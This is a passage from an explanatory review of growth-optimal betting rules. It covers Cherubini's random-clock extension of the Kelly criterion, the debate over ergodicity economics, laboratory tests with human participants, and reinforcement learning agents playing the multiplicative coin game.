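The estimates are almost certainly daily. If 0.730 were the variance of a yearly clock, the daily variance would be 252 times larger, or 184. The variance gamma formula would then give daily returns a kurtosis of about 555, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis of share index returns is far lower than 555 in a quiet period such as 1992 to 1994. The uniform bet, however, is far too volatile to represent a single day. If one round of it lasts a year, a daily variance of 0.730 falls to 0.003,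 and the best stake under the generalized rule becomes 63.3% instead of 63.5%. Even if the returns were clock-averaged, the clock would hardly matter to an investor who rebalances once a year.

### Gamma and inverse Gaussian clocks compared

The generalized rule requires a particular clock, so Cherubini also tests how much the choice matters. For the 0.53 coin, he compares the gamma clock with an inverse Gaussian clock of the same variance, 0.5. He reports that the inverse Gaussian growth curve lies much closer to Kelly's than to the gamma curve, and takes this as a sign that the type of clock can make a substantial difference.

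The formula he prints for the inverse Gaussian case contains a mistake. The penalty should be θ/2 times the average squared log return,

p(log(1+f))² + q(log(1−f))²,

but his equation puts the probabilities inside the squares:

(p log(1+f))² + (q log(1−f))².

For a nearly fair coin, p and q are each about a half and their squares about a quarter, so the mistake halves the penalty. With the printed formula, the best stake is 4.8% and the ruin threshold is 9.6%, which brings the curve considerably closer to Kelly's. With the correct formula, the best stake is 4.0% and gives a growth rate of 0.120%, the same as for the gamma clock to the last digit shown.

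The two clocks also give similar stakes for larger bets. For the uniform return between −70% and +100% and the largest clock variance in the table, the best stake is 37.2% with the gamma clock and 37.0% with the inverse Gaussian clock. In these examples, the stake depends on the clock's variance and hardly at all on the rest of its distribution.

### Uncertainty about the clock

Cherubini nevertheless bases his main conclusion on the choice of clock. Kelly's rule uses the logarithm and has no parameter to estimate, whereas an investor using the generalized rule must choose a type of clock and estimate its variance, and may get either wrong. He argues that even someone who lived forever would not know what growth rate to expect, because it depends on the clock's distribution. He calls this model risk or Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that can't be given probabilities, and thinks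 it shows that Samuelson was right to claim that attitudes to risk matter at any horizon. He also presents it as a contribution to the debate that Ford and Kay opened with their critique of growth-optimal rules.

This argument differs from the claim that chance variation in the clock survives in the long run, which the law of large numbers rules out. An investor can be ignorant of a distribution however many draws from it lie ahead. But his ignorance affects his stake only if he knows the clock-averaged returns and not the actual ones, and it lessens as he invests, because the average logarithm of the returns he receives converges to his true growth rate, whatever the clock. Still, he learns so slowly that Cherubini's worry is reasonable over any practical horizon. A bettor who stakes 6% on the coin with clock-averaged returns and θ = 0.5 has a growth rate of 0.090% per bet, with a standard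 deviation of about 7.4%, so he needs around 27,000 bets before the average is two standard errors above zero.

Getting the clock wrong probably reduces growth less than some other mistakes do. Cherubini observes that, in his table, ignoring the clock does more damage than misjudging its variance. An investor who believes the variance is 0.382 when it is 0.730 stakes 46.5% instead of 37.2%, and by the generalized rule his growth falls only from 2.72% to 2.55%. Errors about the mean return are far worse. In Thorp's calculations for small, frequent bets, if an investor believes the mean excess return is twice its true value and stakes the full Kelly amount, his money grows no faster than cash. He would have reached the maximum growth rate by staking half as much. Thorp uses this to argue for betting less than Kelly's formula recommends, and his argument doesn't depend on a theory of market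 time.

To handle the uncertainty, Cherubini turns to the theory of acceptable investments, which Alexander Cherny and Dilip Madan developed from earlier work on measures of financial risk. It replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. An investment is acceptable at level x if its expected profit is not negative under any distribution in the set for that level, and the sets grow wider as x rises. The index of acceptability is the highest level that the investment passes, so a high index means that it can withstand large errors in the assumed probabilities. Cherubini carries this over to compounded returns by requiring that

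E[exp(s̄Z)] ≥ 1

for every clock in the set, where s̄ is the average growth rate per unit of market time. He then uses a result by Mulinacci and Ricci on how the moment generating function changes when one distorts the probabilities.

As written, this condition cannot rank investments. Market time is always positive, so if s̄ is positive, exp(s̄Z) is above 1 for every possible reading of every clock and the investment passes at every level, while if s̄ is negative, it fails at every level. The condition becomes informative if the investor knows the clock-averaged returns, because s̄ then depends on which clock is true. This interpretation also matches Cherubini's stated aim in his abstract of keeping the stake below the ruin threshold for a whole family of clocks.

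For the coin, let the set at level x contain all gamma clocks with a variance of up to x. A stake f is acceptable at that level if it does not exceed the ruin threshold of about 2(p−q)/(1+x), so its index is 2(p−q)/f − 1. A stake of 8% has an index of 0.5, Kelly's 6% has an index of 1, and 4% has an index of 2. The index rises without limit as the stake approaches zero, so the investor still has to decide how much growth to give up for protection.

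## Ergodicity economics and its tests on people and learning agents

Ergodicity economics also derives attitudes to risk from how wealth grows, but by a different mechanism from Carr and Cherubini's. The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues have developed it since 2011. They hold that the expected value of money or utility should guide a person's decision only if it describes what happens to that person over time.

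### The coin that adds 50% or takes 40%

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a fair coin toss that turns $1 into $1.50 or $0.60. The expected gain is 5 cents, but they argue that evaluating the gamble requires knowing how it repeats. If every toss adds 50 cents or takes 40 cents, the player gains an average of 5 cents a toss in the long run. If every toss instead adds 50% or takes 40% of his current wealth, the ensemble average grows by 5% a toss, but a win and a loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run he loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, only about 14% of players have more than they started with.

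The mathematics is the same as in Samuelson's gamble of 1971. A bettor following Kelly's rule would stake a quarter of their wealth on each toss, for a growth rate of 0.6%, and any stake above a half shrinks wealth in the long run. Peters and his colleagues add the interpretation that the logarithm reflects how wealth multiplies. In their view, the same person should use a linear function when gains add up instead.

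### When expected utility and growth agree

Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend this to other kinds of growth. They look for an ergodicity transformation, a function v of wealth whose changes have the same ensemble average and time average. The long-run growth rate is then the limit of the change in v divided by the time elapsed. If this limit exists and equals the expected rate of change of v, an agent whose utility function is v makes the same choices by maximizing expected utility as by maximizing long-run growth.

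As in Kelly's derivation, the law of large numbers guarantees this if the changes in v over equal intervals are independent and identically distributed. If wealth moves without jumps, v is then a Brownian motion with constant drift, so the slope of v at each level of wealth is inversely proportional to the size of the fluctuations there. Such a function exists only if the drift of wealth also satisfies a matching condition.

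Power utility follows if the fluctuations are proportional to x^η, where x is wealth and η = 1 − γ is the usual measure of risk aversion.

| Utility function | η | γ | Size of fluctuations, in money, when wealth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| 2√x | 0.5 | 0.5 | × 1.41 |
| log x | 1 | 0 | × 2 |
| −2/√x | 1.5 | −0.5 | × 2.83 |

The last row is the function that Carr and Cherubini derive from a gamma clock with a variance of 0.5. For Peters and Adamou, it would suit someone whose wealth fluctuates more in percentage terms as he gets richer. But in the random-clock model, the return exp(sZ) has the same distribution at every level of wealth. The steps of log wealth are independent and identically distributed, so the logarithm is the function that meets the condition. The gamma-clock function does not meet it, because a return R changes the function by W^γ(R^γ − 1)/γ, which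 depends on W. With γ = −0.5, the same return changes it by a tenth as much when wealth is a hundred times larger.

The construction also has a problem for every γ below zero, the range that describes Samuelson's cautious investors. Peters and Adamou note that the function (x^γ − 1)/γ then has an upper bound, −1/γ. A Brownian motion with upward drift reaches any such bound in finite time, and wealth is infinite there. They suggest boundary conditions to keep the path within its range, but a bounded quantity cannot grow at a positive rate forever. Its long-run growth rate therefore can't rank favourable investments.

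Peters and Adamou also overstate the harm of using any other utility function. They write that an expected-utility maximizer is "guaranteed (with probability one) to lose actual utility over time" unless the function is the ergodicity transformation. Harriet, the cautious investor in Samuelson's letters to Ziemba, is a counterexample. Her wealth grows by about 18% a round in the long run, so her utility rises with probability one. She still ends up poorer than the log investor, whose wealth grows by 25%.

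### Objections from economists

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) argue in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those a person faces only once, and its standard justifications do not involve averages over time or over people. Expected utility can be a sensible guide even if nobody actually receives it.

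They also give a counterexample to ranking by growth. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B has a one in 10,000 chance each round of dividing wealth by 10^200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by 10. B almost certainly leaves $10 million, but its growth rate is lower because of the rare disaster. A is more likely than not to be ahead only after about 7,000 rounds. By then A has left the player with practically nothing, while B still has almost an even chance of having produced an enormous fortune. The example counts equally against log utility, since a person with log utility would choose A even for a single round.

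Peters and Gell-Mann respond to such cases by arguing that one-shot gambles are ill-conceived, because any gamble affects what a person can do afterwards. They say their methods are not meant for someone who will die right after the toss. This restriction is fair, but it leaves open how many rounds are enough for the methods to apply. Doctor and colleagues add that a single growth rate leaves out what people consume along the way, which they also care about. For example, people may want more to spend while raising children.

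In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that it is always incompatible with expected utility theory and that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty needs psychology. In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) respond that Ford and Kay are wrong to think the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that uncertainty is large where their model operates and that experiments can distinguish ergodicity economics from expected utility theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues misread them and did not answer their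 criticism.

Ford and Kay have the stronger case on the justification. Peters and Adamou define the better process as the one that, after a long enough wait, will be ahead with a probability as close to one as desired, and they say randomness vanishes only in the limit. Before that limit, a person needs another reason to disregard the chance of ending up behind or the size of a rare gain. Hulme and colleagues' reply does support the theory as a prediction of behaviour, since people might follow the growth rate under large uncertainty whether or not they have a good reason to. The claim of incompatibility is consistent with Peters and Adamou's result, because the agreement they show holds within one kind of growth, and a person who changes utility functions whenever the dynamics change does not have a fixed utility of wealth.

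Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, objects that the theory makes almost no falsifiable predictions. The one he concedes is that a growth-maximizer puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of wealth into a stock with expected return μ and volatility σ when cash pays r. An investor with power utility and risk aversion η puts in (μ − r)/(ησ²). For a stock that returns five percentage points more than cash, with a volatility of 20%, growth-maximizers should borrow to invest 125% of their wealth, and an investor with η = 2 should invest 62.5%. Toda also describes a person who earns, spends and invests over three periods of life. Standard theory determines how much this person should consume and invest, and he doubts that ergodicity economics ever will.

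His charge that the theory is untestable is too strong. Peters and Adamou had circulated a first version of their result in 2018, and it predicts that a person's apparent utility function will change if the way their wealth grows changes. He is right about consumption, since their model contains only wealth. The theory can also be hard to refute for a reason he does not mention. Peters and Adamou prove that for any utility function with a smooth enough inverse, some kind of growth makes it optimal, and they suggest treating people's choices as evidence of the growth they believe they face. Any behaviour would then fit the theory, unless the researcher knows the dynamics independently, as in a laboratory.

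### The Copenhagen experiment

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, ran the first such test, with 18 participants in a brain scanner. On each of two days, participants received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and learned by watching how nine abstract images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a factor between roughly a half and two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of images, where each pair was a gamble with an equal chance of either image's effect. They did not see the outcomes. At the end of the day, the researchers picked ten outcomes at random and applied them to the participant's wealth.

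Growth-maximizers should have an η of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average shift was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. Every participant was closer to the growth prediction than to a constant η. A simpler analysis gives weaker support. It uses the 25 choices, out of 312, in which linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles. Participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, but also 49% of the time on the additive day, when growth-maximizers would prefer the linear one.

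Doctor and colleagues criticized an early version of the study for treating every choice as if its outcome were the final payout. They also argued that multiplied outcomes are harder to work out than added ones, so participants may have been averse to ambiguity rather than risk.

The limits on payouts may also have contributed. Participants could earn between 0 and 2,000 kroner a day. If ten outcomes each double or halve 1,000 kroner, the average payout is 9,313 kroner without the ceiling but only 1,059 with it. Someone who knew of the ceiling and cared only about the average payout would therefore have avoided risk on the multiplicative day. On the additive day, the floor and the ceiling were equally far from the starting sum, so they gave much less reason for caution.

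Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, replicated the experiment with 58 participants and a preregistered analysis plan. Participants now saw their wealth and every outcome, made 160 choices per session and received a payout proportional to their final wealth in the game. The group estimates of η were 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative session (95% interval 0.66 to 1.46). All 58 participants were more risk-averse in the multiplicative session. Individual differences persisted, with a correlation of 0.44 between participants' estimates in the two sessions, so Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory needs both dynamics and personal traits.

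Displaying wealth and outcomes reduces the ambiguity that Doctor and colleagues had criticized, and the payout ceiling of 5,000 kroner was ten times the average payout. The analysis still applies utility to wealth after each choice rather than to the final payout, so it rejects only a simple version of expected utility theory. Peters also co-wrote the paper, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

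### Choices under time pressure

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, tested 81 economics students in Brussels. Each student made 80 online choices between two bets, in an additive and a multiplicative part. Apart from ten easy checks, the two bets had the same expected value but different variances, so the safer bet always had the higher growth rate in the multiplicative part. About half the students saw a clock counting up beside the bets.

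In the additive part, the clock made no detectable difference. In the multiplicative part, students who saw it chose the safer bet significantly more often (p = 0.00007). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues infer that people intuitively favour long-run growth and move back towards expected value, which these students had been taught, when they reflect for longer. The evidence is indirect because the test compares students with and without a clock and does not measure how each student's risk aversion changes between the two parts. Only the six students with the most final wealth won prizes, which rewards risk-taking.

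None of these experiments tests Carr and Cherubini's rule. Skjold and colleagues tested only additive and multiplicative growth. They cite Carr and Cherubini's article for an example of dynamics that require a different transformation, but in the random-clock model the transformation is still the logarithm.

### Learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn rewards, usually with the goal of the highest expected total. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe such a program playing Peters's coin game. It starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss. Since the coin gains 5% on average, staking everything maximizes the expected total. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used training algorithm, produced less extreme strategies, but they still lost money in the long run.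 Using the average reward per step over an infinite horizon would not help, because that method also takes an expected value before averaging over time.

Baumann and colleagues review three remedies, and each improved results on a version of the coin game. One estimates how the size of the rewards varies with accumulated wealth and derives a transformation that evens out the fluctuations. The program then learns from changes in transformed wealth. This method requires a record of returns before training can start.

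Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead maximize a weighted mix of expected reward and an estimate of long-run growth. They compute the estimate by summing the rewards in a window of N steps and taking the N-th root, keeping the sum's sign. For positive totals this is a power function with γ = 1/N, so a longer window brings it closer to the logarithm. The method beat standard learning in several simulated control tasks, but the user must choose the weight and the window, and it works only with discrete actions.

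The third remedy has the program face the same choice many times within one training episode, without changing the rewards. Over a long episode, very few simulated histories contain the enormous gains that raise the expected value, so the program learns from typical outcomes. The remedy seems to depend on limited sampling, because with enough simulated histories the rare enormous gains would raise the average again.

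Researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments. Baumann and colleagues also give the example of a delivery robot, which illustrates a different problem. A direct route earns an average of 89 points a trip but carries a 1% risk of destroying the robot, while a safe route earns 80. They argue that the average is misleading because the robot will eventually be destroyed. But the expected total over many trips already accounts for this, and over 23 or more trips it is higher for the safe route. The mistake here is to look only one trip ahead, whereas with the coin, staking everything maximises expected wealth at every horizon.

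### One history or many

Peters and Adamou accept an expected value as relevant to an individual in two cases, when the quantity is ergodic or when a large group actually pools its results. In the coin game, if players toss separate coins and share their wealth equally after every round, two players still lose 0.2% a round, but three gain 1.6% and ten gain 3.9%. As the group grows, the rate approaches 4.9%, the growth rate of the ensemble average.

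The players must share after every round. If they wait until after 100 tosses, the average depends mainly on players who have won about 71 times, and only about one player in 60,000 does that well. The coins must also be independent, because a group that bets on a single coin is in the same position as one player. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* (Steiner, Robson and Larry Samuelson, 2022) makes a related distinction. It shows that maximizing growth is equivalent to maximizing utility when the risks are individual, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when everyone shares them.

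A program that reinvests a single account should therefore maximize expected log wealth if its owner wants long-run growth. A company that runs thousands of robots with independent risks and pools their earnings can maximize each robot's expected earnings. An agent that never reinvests, like Kelly's gambler who bets a dollar a week, can also maximize expected earnings. These rules assume that growth is the goal, and as Samuelson argued, an owner who cares about final wealth may reasonably prefer a safer strategy.

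### Unbounded payoffs

The St Petersburg game pays 2^n with probability 2^−n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its expected payout is infinite, but the expected logarithm of the payout is finite. If the prize grows fast enough, the expected logarithm is infinite too. For example, if the game multiplies wealth by exp(2^n) with probability 2^−n, each term adds 2^n × 2^−n = 1 to the expected logarithm. The mathematician Karl Menger concluded from games like this that utility must be bounded. Peters and Gell-Mann reject his argument and see no good reason for a bound.

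The gamma-clock function, (1 − R^−θ)/θ, never exceeds 1/θ, so it gives every such game a finite value. With θ = 0.5, the game above is worth 1.56, the same as a guaranteed 20.6-fold return. Carr and Cherubini did not propose this as a solution to the paradox. The finite value also depends on the type of clock. The inverse Gaussian function falls without limit for very large returns and gives the same game a value of minus infinity, even though the player always multiplies his wealth by at least 7.4.

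Even for the gamma clock, the bound reflects only how unevenly a market runs, and a steadier market would raise it. It is therefore no reason to think that moral value, or anything else people care about, has a limit. Ford made a similar point about ergodicity economics on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that anyone who uses it for ethical decisions needs a positive reason to do so, beyond wanting to avoid the paradoxes of expected value.
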